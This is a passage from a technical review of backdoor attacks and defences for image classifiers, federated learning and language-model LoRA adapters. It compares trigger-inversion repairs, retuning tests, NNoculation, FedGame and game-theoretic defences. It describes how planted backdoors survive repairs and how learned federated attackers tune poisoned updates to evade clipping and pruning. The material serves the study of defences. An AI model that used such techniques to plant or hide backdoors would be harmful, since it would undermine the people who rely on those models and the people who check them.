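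The evidence is better on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs with 200 classes. With access to the weights, the method succeeded 71.04% of the time on repaired models and 39.76% on clean ones. With queries only, the rates were 40.81% on repaired models and 14.02% on clean ones. The repaired models were clearly more vulnerable, so part of the backdoor probably remained.

Adding random noise to each input was a poor defence. At the highest noise level tested, clean accuracy fell to 67–70%, but the altered triggers still worked 57–75% of the time.

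### Repairing with the planted trigger

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used a test that separates leftover backdoors from ordinary weaknesses more clearly. They fine-tuned each repaired model for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of which carried the planted trigger and the target label (1 to 10 for CIFAR-10, depending on the attack). The test shows how quickly the backdoor returns. A clean model learns little from so few examples, so a model that relearns the backdoor at once has probably kept part of it. An attacker who can only send inputs could not fine-tune the model this way.

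The table shows attack success rates before and after this retuning. PAM, in the last row, is the defence that Min and colleagues propose.

| CIFAR-10 model | Patch, before | Patch, after | Blended noise, before | Blended noise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.57% | 0.20% | 0.90% | 8.12% |
| Repaired with the planted trigger | 0.94% | 1.08% | 3.37% | 4.93% |
| Repaired with BTI-DBF's recovered trigger | 1.08% | 100% | 0.00% | 99.8% |
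| Repaired with I-BAU | 1.61% | 100% | 5.77% | 100% |
| Pruned with ANP | 4.24% | 100% | 0.30% | 54.93% |
| Repaired with PAM | 1.14% | 3.90% | 1.67% | 2.69% |

For the patch, the attack success rate was at first about 1% whether the repair used the planted trigger or the recovered one. After retuning, it was 1.08% for the repair with the planted trigger and 100% for the repair with the recovered one. The two repairs also differ in other ways, but this is strong evidence that repairing with a recovered trigger can suppress a backdoor without removing it.

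Min and colleagues also turned the test into an attack that works by altering inputs. They trained a small network to add a faint change to each image so that the repaired model would respond as the retuned one did. To filter out ordinary adversarial examples, they penalised changes that also fooled a model repaired with the planted trigger. The altered images raised attack success by an average of 66.13 points on repaired models and had little effect on clean models.

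The paper describes this attack as needing only queries, but the small network is trained using a retuned copy of the repaired model, which an outsider would not normally have. A more realistic attacker would train it using their own repaired models and hope the result carries over. When the target had a different repair from the models used in training, the average success rate was 32.1%.

To explain why the planted trigger gives a more lasting repair, the researchers mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

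$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

At $t = 0.5$, the mixture contains equal parts of the repaired and backdoored weights. With most repairs, the backdoor began to return at around this point, with attack success rising above 20%. After repair with the planted trigger, attack success stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. Most repairs apparently stopped as soon as the trigger failed, when the weights were still close to ones with a working backdoor.

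Path-Aware Minimization, or PAM, tries to push the weights further away. It uses clean images and images with BTI-DBF's recovered trigger, all correctly labelled, and solves

$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(f\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|};\; x\right),\, y\right)\right]$$

where $W$ is the current weights and $\rho$ is now the length of a step. Before each update, PAM moves temporarily from the current weights towards the backdoored ones, where the backdoor is more active. It computes the gradient there, then applies it to the current weights. Training therefore continues to work against the backdoor after the trigger has stopped working on the current model.

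Across four attacks on one CIFAR-10 network, PAM reduced the average attack success rate to 2.24%, and retuning raised it to only 4.55%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. However, Min and colleagues used a longer step for some attacks than for others, and a real defender would not know which attack had been used. They report that the results vary little once the step is longer than 0.3.

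### Newer tests of whether repairs hold

PAM did much worse in a later comparison. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated both tests on ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows average attack success rates, along with clean accuracy after the repair. Before the repair, the backdoored models averaged 90.32% clean accuracy.

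| Repair | After repair | After retuning | With altered inputs | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 0.44% | 10.04% | 1.47% | 87.35% |
| BTI-DBF | 25.49% | 68.33% | 56.19% | 85.91% |
| ANP | 17.07% | 51.35% | 44.99% | 86.34% |
| PAM | 12.86% | 45.18% | 30.72% | 83.14% |
| BI-BAU | 3.91% | 12.48% | 5.75% | 84.18% |

PAM relies on the trigger that BTI-DBF recovers, so errors in that trigger carry over to PAM. It performed poorly against triggers whose features overlap with those of the target class. One such attack had a success rate of 0.00% after the repair and 72.66% after retuning. Even with a simple patch trigger, the success rate returned to 58.10%, compared with 3.90% in the original paper. Differences in how the two teams trained and tuned their models may explain part of that gap.

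Zhu, Wei and colleagues propose BI-BAU, which alternates between search and repair, as I-BAU does. The version in the table needs neither a recovered trigger nor the target label. BI-BAU adds terms that steer each perturbation towards whatever distinguishes the backdoored model from the current one, while protecting the features of the normal task. These terms account for most of its resistance to retuning. In a smaller test with four attacks, ordinary adversarial training left an attack success rate of 5.32%, which retuning raised to 65.67%. With the extra terms, the rate was 1.60% after the repair and 5.50% after retuning.

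Clean accuracy fell by about 6 points on average, and by much more under attacks designed to entangle the trigger with the target class. BI-BAU kept the attack success rate below 10% after retuning, but clean accuracy fell to about 75%.

Retuning may also overstate how much of a backdoor survives repair. One attack, which uses a reflection as its trigger, worked on 2.60% of images after repair with the planted trigger, but on 70.80% after retuning. Altered inputs succeeded only 4.30% of the time on the same repaired model. The reflection may be easy to learn from a few examples, in which case its return does not show that the repair left the backdoor in place.

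Other teams have begun testing their own repairs this way, with mixed results. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that in half of the cases tested on GTSRB, altered triggers worked less than half of the time. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained repaired models, which respond to pictures in text, on poisoned samples. After two pruning-based repairs, as few as 50 poisoned samples brought back a high attack success rate. The rate rose more slowly after the paper's own repair, which removes the directions in weight space that the backdoor uses. The comparison does not include a clean model, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the models learning the backdoor anew.

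Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, show why a clean model matters. They studied LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to adapt a language model to a task. A quick repair, which removes the direction in which a trigger most changes the adapter's output, cut attack success from 60.4% to 0.0%. Training for one epoch on five poisoned samples then raised attack success to 100%.

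The clean base model was still at 0% after one epoch, so the repaired adapter had clearly kept something. But after two epochs the clean model had also reached 100%, so a two-epoch test would have shown no difference between them.

Fu and Gao's own repair stayed at 0% after one epoch of retuning and reached about 43% after two, less than half the clean model's rate. Removing the backdoor can't explain this gap, because the clean model never had one. They attribute the extra resistance to the harmless directions they add to the adapter, which make the poisoned samples harder to learn. A good score in a retuning test can therefore reflect resistance to new learning as well as removal of the old backdoor.

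### What a defender can check

All of these tests use the planted trigger, which the defender doesn't have. After unlearning, the attack success rate on the recovered trigger will almost always be low, because the defender has trained the model to ignore that pattern. But the planted trigger may still work, as in Trojan Square, and so may another trigger that the attacker has kept in reserve. Even a low success rate on the planted trigger would not rule out that an altered version of it works.

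A more informative check is to search the repaired model again from different starting points and with a different inversion method. The defender could also recover several triggers before the repair, use some of them to repair the model and keep the rest for testing. If the unused triggers still work, the repair was too narrow; if they no longer work, that is only moderately reassuring, because both sets came from the same kind of search and are likely to omit the same kinds of trigger.

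A defender can also fine-tune a spare copy of the repaired model on a few images that carry the recovered trigger and the target label, then compare how fast it relearns the trigger with how fast a clean model learns the same pattern. Someone who downloads a LoRA adapter usually has the clean base model for this comparison, but someone who buys a finished image classifier usually does not. The buyer could instead teach another copy of the repaired model a new pattern of similar size and check whether the recovered trigger returns much faster. If it does, that would be a good reason to repeat the repair. A slow return would reveal little about the planted trigger if the recovered trigger relies on different neurons.

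## Why does inference lag behind an attacker who is still poisoning the model?

After a repair, an attacker who can only submit inputs can exploit only what the repair left in the weights. A malicious client in federated learning can also reinsert the backdoor, because the server keeps accepting training updates.

Li and colleagues criticize infer-then-counter in one paragraph of the related-work section of *Meta Stackelberg Game*. They object that the approach requires knowing the kind of attack in advance, relies on offline inference, and does not carry over directly to mixed attacks, in which some clients plant a backdoor while others carry out a different kind of attack. They also argue that recent attempts at online inference cover few types of attack and do not scale.

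The paper cites no experiment that runs Neural Cleanse against an online attacker, and its appendices don't contain one. The appendices do include Neural Cleanse as part of the paper's own defence. The server runs it on the shared model during training, along with a method that reconstructs clients' data, and the defence works better with these two methods than without them. These experiments therefore show that trigger inversion doesn't have to be done offline.

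The paragraph also gives a poor example of an online backdoor attack. It cites *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (2022), which the paper's own list of attacks classifies as untargeted poisoning, an attack meant to make the model worse in general. The attack that fits the description came a year later.

### Unknown and mixed attacks

Li and colleagues define an attack's type by its objective, method and configuration, which includes the trigger and target label. Trigger inversion recovers part of the configuration but assumes that the objective is to plant a backdoor. If the malicious clients only want to lower accuracy, there is no trigger to find.

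A server would notice an untargeted attack without a search, though, because even a small set of clean data would reveal the drop in accuracy. In the 2024 paper's CIFAR-10 simulations, with plain averaging of the updates, one such attack, inner product manipulation, cut accuracy from 70.8% to 13.7%. The need to know the type of attack in advance is a more serious problem among backdoors, since a search designed for patch triggers can miss one that warps the image.

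Mixed attacks are harder to handle with a single defence. In the same simulations, attackers combined inner product manipulation with an ordinary backdoor. NeuroClip, a form of activation clipping, almost eliminated the backdoor at all three settings tested, but it left accuracy at 10%, no better than guessing. When the server also used FLTrust, a rule that compares each client's update with one the server computes from its own clean data, accuracy rose to 68.2% and the attack success rate was 2.7%.

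This pair of defences failed against another mixture, in which the backdoor clients split the trigger among themselves. The attack success rate was 84.2%, but it was 99.5% when the split-trigger attack ran alone, so the mixing did not cause the failure.

None of these combinations included trigger inversion, but they suggest that a defender facing a mixed attack needs one defence to protect accuracy during training and another to remove the backdoor. A trigger search could plausibly be part of the second. Li and colleagues object that combined defences interfere with each other and need manual tuning, which would hardly be possible on a real server without knowing the attack. The objection is fair, but it applies to most repairs as much as to inversion.

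### An attacker that reacts to the shared model

The online attackers in the 2024 paper come from two earlier papers by some of the same researchers. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error to earn a high total reward. The policy in the 2022 paper chooses updates that lower the shared model's accuracy. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* adapts the idea to backdoors.

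The attacker picks the trigger and target label in advance, then learns how best to plant the backdoor:

1. Build a simulator of the federated system. The malicious clients use their own data in place of the honest clients' data. They also need to know how many clients there are, how many the server samples, how honest clients train and which defence the server uses.
2. In each simulated round, give the policy the last two hidden layers of the shared model and the number of malicious clients selected.
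3. Let the policy choose how to train on a mixture of clean and stamped images. It sets the share of stamped images, the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate.
4. Let it choose how far to move the result back towards an honest update, so that the update looks less suspicious.
5. Score the new shared model and adjust the policy. After 80,000 training steps, use the policy in the real system.

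Step 4 compares the malicious update $\tilde g$ with the update $g$ that the attacker would get from clean data alone. In each layer, it selects the entries that differ most and changes them to

$$\tilde g_i - \beta\,(\tilde g_i - g_i)$$

If a malicious entry is 0.8, the honest one is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the client sends 0.5. The policy sets $\beta$ and the share of entries to change.

The reward in a round with at least one malicious client is

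$$r^t = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,F(\hat w^{t+1}, U) + (1-\lambda)\,F(\hat w^{t+1}, U')\big]$$

where $F$ is the average loss, $U$ is the clean data, and $U'$ is the poisoned data, in which stamped images carry the target label. The weight $\lambda$ balances normal performance against the backdoor. The model $\hat w^{t+1}$ is the next shared model after any repair that the server applies, so the policy learns to plant backdoors that survive that repair. It also maximises the total reward over many rounds, which can justify a weaker update now if it leads to a stronger backdoor later.

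The experiments used the same numbers of clients as the 2024 simulations. The server first used either Krum, which adopts a single client's update, or the median, which takes the middle value of each entry across clients. Against either rule, the learned attack's success rate reached about 100% within 100 rounds and stayed there. The success rate of a standard attack with fixed settings fluctuated and never got as high. When the server limited the size of each update, the learned attack reached about 100% after 220 rounds, while the standard one stayed below 50%. Neuron clipping and pruning both weakened the standard attack but not the learned one.

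The backdoor also lasted longer. When the attackers stopped after 100 rounds, the learned attack still worked 80% of the time at round 300, compared with less than 40% for each of three other attacks.

The 2024 paper gives further evidence that reacting to the model helps the attacker. On MNIST, against a defence that limits the updates and adds noise, the learned attack had an average success rate of 89.9%, compared with 42.5% for the standard attack.

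These results are a strong argument against fixed aggregation rules and simple pruning, but a weaker one against trigger inversion, which the 2023 paper did not test. The attacker adapts its updates but keeps the same trigger, so a trigger recovered at round 100 would still be useful at round 200. The defender could keep training the model against it or use it to filter inputs. The filter would need a new list of the neurons that respond to the trigger after each round, but making one takes only a few runs of the model on images with and without the trigger.

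The CIFAR-10 backdoor, which makes the model classify airplanes as trucks, might escape Neural Cleanse if its trigger has little effect on other images, but that would also happen on a copy of the model whose weights no longer change.

The attacker in the 2023 paper also learns its policy offline, because malicious clients would get too few opportunities and too little feedback to learn during the real training run. The policy reacts to each new model, but it relies on a simulator built beforehand. In one test, the attacker assumed that the server just averaged the updates, but the server limited their size. The attack failed because the policy had learned to send aggressive updates, which the limit stopped.

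### Triggers that change or come in pieces

An attacker who also changes the trigger poses a more direct problem for inversion. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier attackers fixed the trigger in advance or tuned it only to their own data and local model, ignoring how the shared model changes during training. Those attacks have low success rates when the attacker's budget is limited, and *A3FL* reports that they fade quickly once the attacker stops. According to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), the A3FL attack instead keeps adapting the trigger so that it stays effective as the model changes.

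A trigger recovered from an earlier round may then be out of date. But earlier poisoned updates trained the model to respond to earlier versions of the trigger, and switching to a completely different pattern would waste much of that training, so the attacker probably keeps successive triggers similar. If so, a recently recovered trigger would still be useful for repairing the model, though an older one would be less useful.

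In *FTA*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) replace the single trigger with a generator that learns how to alter each image. They list trigger inversion among the defences that catch ordinary universal triggers. Neural Cleanse has the same difficulty with such a generator as with input-aware triggers, and running the search more often would not help.

Attackers can also divide a trigger among several clients. In the distributed backdoor attack, or DBA, four malicious clients each train on one piece of a pattern, and the attacker later presents the whole pattern. Its developers reported that this works better than one client training on the full trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) object in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the trigger, because four clients also send more poisoned updates than one client does.

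A review of 19 studies of split-trigger attacks found none that compared a split trigger with a full trigger used by the same number of attackers. The same paper then used 875 federated training runs to separate the effect of splitting the trigger from the effect of adding attackers. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every comparison, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. Splitting helped most when the pieces were in the four corners of the image, and it didn't help in the usual compact layout of the distributed backdoor attack (DBA).

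Splitting the trigger among clients has a larger effect on what the model learns. When the clients trained on pieces, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% when every client trained on the full trigger. In 19 of 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone worked at least 80% of the time. An attacker could therefore end up with several triggers for one target label, and a search that favours small masks might find one piece and miss the others.

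Lian and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 models with 100 clean images. Neural Cleanse weakened the pieces along with the full trigger, and no model that lost the full trigger kept a working piece. But the repair was poor, as the full trigger still worked on 12% to 58% of images and clean accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.6 points. With the pieces in the corners, the attack success rate after repair was 58.4% for the split trigger and 35.4% for the full trigger, although the split trigger was only 7.1 points ahead before repair.

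This is one of the few direct tests of Neural Cleanse on models from federated training. Nobody was poisoning the models during the repair, so lag can't explain the poor result. A defender who ran the same repair faster or more often would still be using a weak method, whatever the attacker did next.

### Inversion during federated training

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2021) had applied trigger inversion to federated learning before the 2024 criticism. Their paper, *FederatedReverse*, presents a method for detecting backdoors and defending against them. *Meta Stackelberg Game* cites it for the counter step of infer-then-counter, in which the defender uses a recovered trigger to mitigate the attack.

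A defence that searches one round's model and repairs a later one works only if the attacker is still using a similar trigger and the same target label. Otherwise, the repair will address the wrong pattern. If the defender prunes or monitors neurons, the backdoor must also still depend on those neurons. The 2023 learned attack keeps its trigger and target label fixed, but its updates can change which neurons the backdoor depends on. An attack that adapts its trigger, such as *A3FL*, also weakens the assumption that the trigger stays similar.

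*FLIP* (2023) describes a defence carried out by the honest clients. They run trigger inversion on the shared model, then harden their local models by training them to resist the recovered triggers. Their updates carry this resistance into the next shared model, where it competes with the malicious updates. The paper also analyses theoretically how hardening affects the attack success rate and clean accuracy.

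*FLIP* already uses a form of inference during operation. Honest clients can repeat the trigger search as the model changes, and the hardening takes effect during training rather than at the end. *FLIP* reports better results than eight other defences against both single-shot attacks, in which the attacker poisons the model once, and continuous ones. *Meta Stackelberg Game* does not cite it, so the claim that inference and adaptation are offline overlooks at least one relevant method.

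Even so, a continuous attack is easier to resist than one that responds to the defence. A client can send poisoned updates in every round without changing its trigger or methods. Within a round, hardening relies on the triggers that honest clients find in the model they have just received, so it helps most if the malicious clients are training on similar triggers. The search also needs suitable clean images, and a client whose data covers only a few classes may have a poor set.

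### How long the search takes

The most obvious reason inference lags is that it takes time. Pan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, write that a server typically waits 1 to 10 minutes for its clients' responses. The server could use this time to search the model it has just sent out for a trigger.

The table compares Neural Cleanse's 2019 running times with ten-minute rounds. The first three rows assume 14.6 seconds per search, the average for the YouTube Face model. The other rows use the times Wang and colleagues reported.

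| Model | Searches | Time | Ten-minute rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 labels | 10 | 2.4 minutes | 0.24 |
| 43 labels | 43 | 10.5 minutes | 1.05 |
| 10 labels, every pair of source and target | 90 | 22 minutes | 2.2 |
| 1,283 labels, faster two-stage method | – | 1.3 hours | 8 |
| 1,283 labels, full scan | 1,283 | 5.2 hours | 31 |
| 2,622 labels (Trojan models) | 2,622 | up to 17 days | about 2,450 |

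The objection about speed is clearly right for the large face recogniser. At the earlier rate of 42%, about 13 of the 31 rounds during the scan would include at least one malicious client. When the scan finished, its results would describe a model that the server had since replaced 31 times. A scan of the Trojan models could take longer than a training run of 1,000 ten-minute rounds, which lasts about a week.

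For a ten-label model, the search would finish in a quarter of a round. CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the datasets used in the 2022 to 2024 papers' argument about adaptive attackers, both have ten labels. At this speed, Neural Cleanse could have searched models trained on them between rounds, unless the rounds lasted only a minute.

These times are only a guide, because they come from a single graphics card of that period, the time per label varies with the network, and the repair takes extra time. Newer methods are faster. *DeTrigger* (2024), which uses gradients to isolate triggers in federated learning and then prunes the weights behind them, reports detection up to 251 times faster than traditional methods. A speedup that large would cut the full YouTube Face scan to about 75 seconds.

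### The order of moves

A faster search does not change the order in which the two sides act. Let $w_t$ be the shared model at the start of round $t$, $I$ the defender's search, and $r_t$ the recovered trigger. Then

$$r_t = I(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\mathrm{Aggr}(\tilde g_t, g_t)$$

Here $\tilde g_t$ and $g_t$ are the malicious and honest updates, Aggr is the rule for combining them, and $\eta$ is the step size. The malicious client chooses $\tilde g_t$ after seeing $w_t$. The search examines the same $w_t$, so even an instant and perfect result contains no information about $\tilde g_t$.

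The server could pause after each round and search $w_{t+1}$ before sending it out. For ten labels, this would add about 40 hours to a run of 1,000 rounds. The honest clients would never receive an unchecked model, but the malicious clients would also receive the repaired model and could tailor their next updates to it. Pan and colleagues similarly argue that an adaptive defence that merely adjusts to what it observes can still fail, because an attacker using reinforcement learning can learn to evade the adjusted version.

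The harm from a one-round lag depends on what the attacker can achieve in one round. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* showed that, without any defence, a single malicious client can plant a backdoor by greatly enlarging its update. Limits on update size prevent this, and with them in place the learned attack needed 220 rounds to reach full strength. If each repair really removed the backdoor, the attacker would have to start again every time and might never make much progress.

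In the retuning tests, though, a few poisoned images often restored the backdoor, and a malicious client could supply them in the next round. The server would dilute that client's update by averaging it with honest ones, so the backdoor would probably return more slowly than in those tests. Lian and colleagues also found that repeated poisoning matters more than the number of clients doing it. In one experiment, a single attacker who sent four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of four attackers who sent one each. An attacker has another chance to poison the model in each round between repairs.

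The defender may still be able to act last. Once the server stops accepting updates, it can search and repair the final model without a time limit, because a malicious client can no longer respond by changing the weights. Li and colleagues assume a schedule of this kind in their 2024 simulations, where the server repairs a separate copy of the model and releases it at the end of training or to a client that leaves early. The repaired weights never return to the training process. Offline inference therefore suits a model with a final round better than one that never stops training or whose clients use every intermediate version.

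Neuron clipping and pruning failed even though they were applied last, because the learned attack had been trained against them in its simulator. An attacker could train against Neural Cleanse in the same way, but it would be slow. If each of the 80,000 training steps required a ten-label search at the 2019 speed, the searches alone would take about 135 days on one graphics card. Faster hardware or a rough substitute for the search could shorten this, but a rough substitute would make the simulator less accurate. The learned attack has already failed once because its simulator contained the wrong defence.

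## Can the defender infer triggers while the system runs?

NNoculation, the 2021 defence by Veldanda and colleagues, learns triggers from live inputs, since an attacker has to present the trigger to use it.

### Learning from suspicious inputs

NNoculation runs as a cycle.

1. Weaken the backdoor. Before the model goes into service, the defender retrains a copy on clean images and on noisy versions of them, in which random values replace 10% to 60% of the pixels. Unusually large training steps help to move the weights away from their backdoored values. The defender tries several settings and picks the largest step size, and then the most noise, that costs no more than about 3 points of clean accuracy.
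2. Compare. The original model and the retrained copy both classify every incoming image. When they disagree, the defender uses the copy's answer and puts the image in quarantine.
3. Imitate the trigger. Once the quarantine holds 200 images, the defender trains a CycleGAN, a system that learns to convert images from one collection so that they could pass for members of another. Here, one collection is 500 clean images and the other is the quarantine.
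4. Retrain. The defender converts clean images with the CycleGAN, keeps their correct labels, and trains both models on the results.
5. Put both models back into service and return to step 2.

Suppose a face recogniser has a backdoor that responds to a certain pair of sunglasses. The original model assigns the target label to anyone wearing them, while the copy often recognises the person, so the photograph goes into quarantine. If most of the quarantined faces are wearing the sunglasses, the CycleGAN learns to add sunglasses to a clean face. The defender knows whose face it was and can label the new image correctly.

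Veldanda and colleagues also tried simply subtracting the average clean image from the average quarantined image. This simpler method worked well for triggers in a fixed position but poorly for triggers that moved around the image.

Noise alone removed much of the backdoor, leaving attack success rates between 0% and about 43%. Against a Post-it note trigger on traffic signs, it did about as well as Neural Cleanse (13.37% versus 12.39%) but reduced clean accuracy more. After the defender had also learned from live inputs, every success rate was below 4%, and most were zero. The success rate for the two-part trigger, which Neural Cleanse had barely affected, fell from 99.9% to 2.31%. Clean accuracy dropped by 3.5 points on average.

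### How often the attacker has to attack

In those tests, 20% of the incoming images carried a trigger. When Veldanda and colleagues varied this share for the sunglasses model, attack success fell almost to zero once the share passed 4%.

A threshold like this is expected because the two models also disagree about some clean images. Retraining with noise lowered the sunglasses model's clean accuracy from 97.89% to 94.18%, so they must disagree on at least 3.7% of clean images. They disagree on about 65% of triggered images, since the trigger still works on the copy about 35% of the time. If 20% of the traffic is triggered, up to 81% of the quarantined images contain the sunglasses. If 4% is triggered, at most 42% do. If only one image in 1,000 is triggered, the share is below 2%, and 200 quarantined images give the CycleGAN at most three or four examples of the trigger.

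Veldanda and colleagues argue that an attacker can't do much damage without using the trigger often enough for the defender to learn it. This is reasonable for a spammer who needs thousands of successes, but less reassuring for a face recogniser that controls a door, where the attacker may need only one.

The method also depends on how many clean images the defender has. With a quarter of the usual number, or about two per person, the sunglasses trigger still worked 33.71% of the time after the full procedure. The noise step is designed for images, so a defender of a language model would need a different way to produce the second model.

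### Switching triggers against NNoculation

Veldanda and colleagues tested a face recogniser against an attacker with three triggers: lipstick, an eyebrow highlighter and sunglasses. Each trigger had its own target label. The attacker first used lipstick and the eyebrow highlighter, then switched to sunglasses after the defender had retrained the models. The table shows how often each trigger worked at each stage.

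| Stage | Lipstick | Eyebrows | Sunglasses | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any defence | 91.5% | 91.4% | 100% | 95.93% |
| After retraining with noise | 30% | 7.12% | 13.77% | 92.13% |
| After learning from lipstick and eyebrows | 0% | 0% | 6.67% | 91.51% |
| After learning from sunglasses | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.31% |

The attacker gained little by keeping the sunglasses trigger in reserve. Noise had already weakened it before anyone used it, and learning the other two triggers halved its remaining effect, perhaps because all three change a face. A reserve trigger that the noise weakened less would have been more useful to the attacker. This result comes from only one model and one switch between triggers.

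An attacker who expects the noise step can add noise to the training images when planting the backdoor. Veldanda and colleagues tested this attack separately, and the full procedure still reduced every success rate to 3.48% or less. They left more advanced attacks for later work.

### The cost of learning from live attacks

The defender learns a new trigger only by receiving it, and some of those attacks will succeed in the meantime. If a trigger still works on a share $s$ of attempts, and the defender needs $N$ caught examples, then the expected numbers are

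$$\text{attempts} = \frac{N}{1-s}, \qquad \text{successes} = \frac{N s}{1-s}$$

With $N$ = 200 and $s$ = 30%, the defender needs about 286 attempts, of which about 86 succeed. At the 6.67% success rate that remained for the sunglasses trigger, about 14 succeed. If a new trigger works 90% of the time, the defender must tolerate 1,800 successes. A trigger that always fools both models never enters the quarantine, so the defender learns nothing from it.

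This calculation assumes that the quarantine contains only triggered images. In practice, some clean images also end up there, so retraining would start after fewer successful attacks but with poorer examples. An attacker could make this worse by submitting strange but harmless images that cause the models to disagree.

It also leaves out training time. Training the CycleGAN took roughly five hours on one 2021 desktop computer, and the attacker can keep attacking during that time. If the system receives 1,000 images an hour, 20% of them carry the trigger, and 30% of those attacks succeed, another 300 attacks succeed during training, compared with 86 during collection. Newer hardware would reduce the training time.

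The formula also doesn't account for the value of each success, and the attacker can change triggers before the defender has collected enough examples. An attacker with several unrelated triggers could force the defender to repeat much of this work for each one.

### FedGame: searching before accepting an update

In federated learning, the server can find evidence of a backdoor before anyone uses it, because the attacker must first send poisoned updates to the server. *FedGame* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses trigger inversion to set how much the server trusts each client in each round.

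1. The server averages all the updates into a temporary model, which it does not send out.
2. It runs Neural Cleanse, or another inversion method, on the temporary model to recover a trigger and a target label.
3. It stamps the recovered trigger on its own clean images and runs each client's model on them. A client whose model often gives the target label receives a low score.
4. It combines the updates again, weighting each one by its client's score, to produce the next shared model.

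If $u_i$ is the change to the weights that client $i$ sends, and $w_t$ is the current shared model, the score and the new model are

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{w_t+u_i}(x') = y'\big], \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_i p_i u_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where $X$ is the server's clean set, $x'$ is an image with the recovered trigger, $y'$ is the recovered target label and $\eta$ is the step size. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the model gives the target label and 0 otherwise.

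Suppose six of ten clients are malicious and their models give the target label to 95% of the stamped images, while the honest models do so for 10%. The malicious clients score 0.05 each and the honest ones 0.9. The malicious clients then have 0.3 of the total weight of 3.9, or about 8%, instead of the 60% they would have in a plain average. In the experiments, malicious clients' scores fell almost to zero after a few rounds.

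FedGame changes the order of moves by making clients commit to their updates before the server searches for a trigger, so the result reflects what the clients did in that round.

Jia and colleagues model the interaction as a game that repeats every round. A malicious client wants a high score but also wants to poison as many training examples as possible. Since it doesn't know which trigger the server will recover, it estimates its score $\tilde p_i$ using its own trigger, then chooses the poisoned share $r_i$ that maximises

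$$\tilde p_i + \lambda r_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much it values poisoning over a good score. It can also adjust the colours of the trigger in each round, as long as the trigger stays in the same place.

On CIFAR-10 with six of ten clients malicious, an attack that enlarges its updates succeeded 8.92% of the time against FedGame and 99.46% against FLTrust. A model trained without any attack gave the target label to 8.39% of the same images, so the backdoor had almost no effect under FedGame. FedGame still worked on MNIST when 80% of the clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, it worked nearly as well when the server's clean images came from a different task, traffic signs, as when they came from CIFAR-10. It lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 6 percentage points, roughly as much as FLTrust did.

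These are the strongest results for trigger inversion against an attacker who is still poisoning the model. But the triggers were mostly small patches, which Neural Cleanse finds easily. FedGame can use any inversion method, but if the chosen method misses the trigger, the scores will not separate malicious clients from honest ones.

If one client in 100 poisons its updates gently over many rounds, a backdoor might build up in the shared model before the search detects it. Honest clients would then start their own training from a backdoored model, and their scores could fall too. When most clients are malicious, the temporary model contains a strong backdoor, which is easy to recover. Jia and colleagues tested malicious shares from 20% upwards and left attackers who plan over many rounds for future work. The learned attack on federated training involves such planning.

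They also prove that the shared model stays close to one trained without an attack, but the proof assumes a loss function with a single lowest point, which deep networks do not have.

Against split triggers, FedGame reduced attack success to 8.81% on CIFAR-10. Lian and colleagues warn that such figures can miss pieces of a trigger that work on their own. They sampled 15 papers that use the distributed backdoor attack as a baseline, and none had checked for this.

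Clients' past behaviour is another source of evidence. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* describes FedBBA, which also treats the server and the malicious clients as opponents in a game but relies on each client's reputation.

### The meta-Stackelberg defence: practising before training

Li and colleagues, who criticised infer-then-counter defences for working offline, propose a server that learns from simulated attacks and then adapts during the real training. They model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the server first commits to a defence policy and the attacker then chooses the most damaging response.

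The policy adapts by adjusting three settings of existing defences in each round. One limits the size of every client's update, another determines how many extreme values the server discards before averaging, and the third controls the strength of neuron clipping or pruning.

The server looks for a policy that it can improve quickly once it meets the real attacker:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[J\big(\theta + \eta\,\hat\nabla J(\tau),\; \phi^*_\xi,\; \xi\big)\Big]$$

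Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\xi$ for the type of attack and $\phi^*_\xi$ for that attacker's best response. $J$ is the server's total reward, which is high when the repaired model performs well. The term $\eta\,\hat\nabla J(\tau)$ is the adjustment the server makes after observing a series of rounds, $\tau$. Because of this term, the formula gives a starting point from which a small adjustment works well, rather than the best fixed policy for an average attack.

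Using both stages worked better than using either alone. On MNIST, under an attack meant to lower accuracy, the shared model averaged 89.5% accuracy when the server both practised and adapted, 61.3% when it only practised, and 41.3% when it only adapted.

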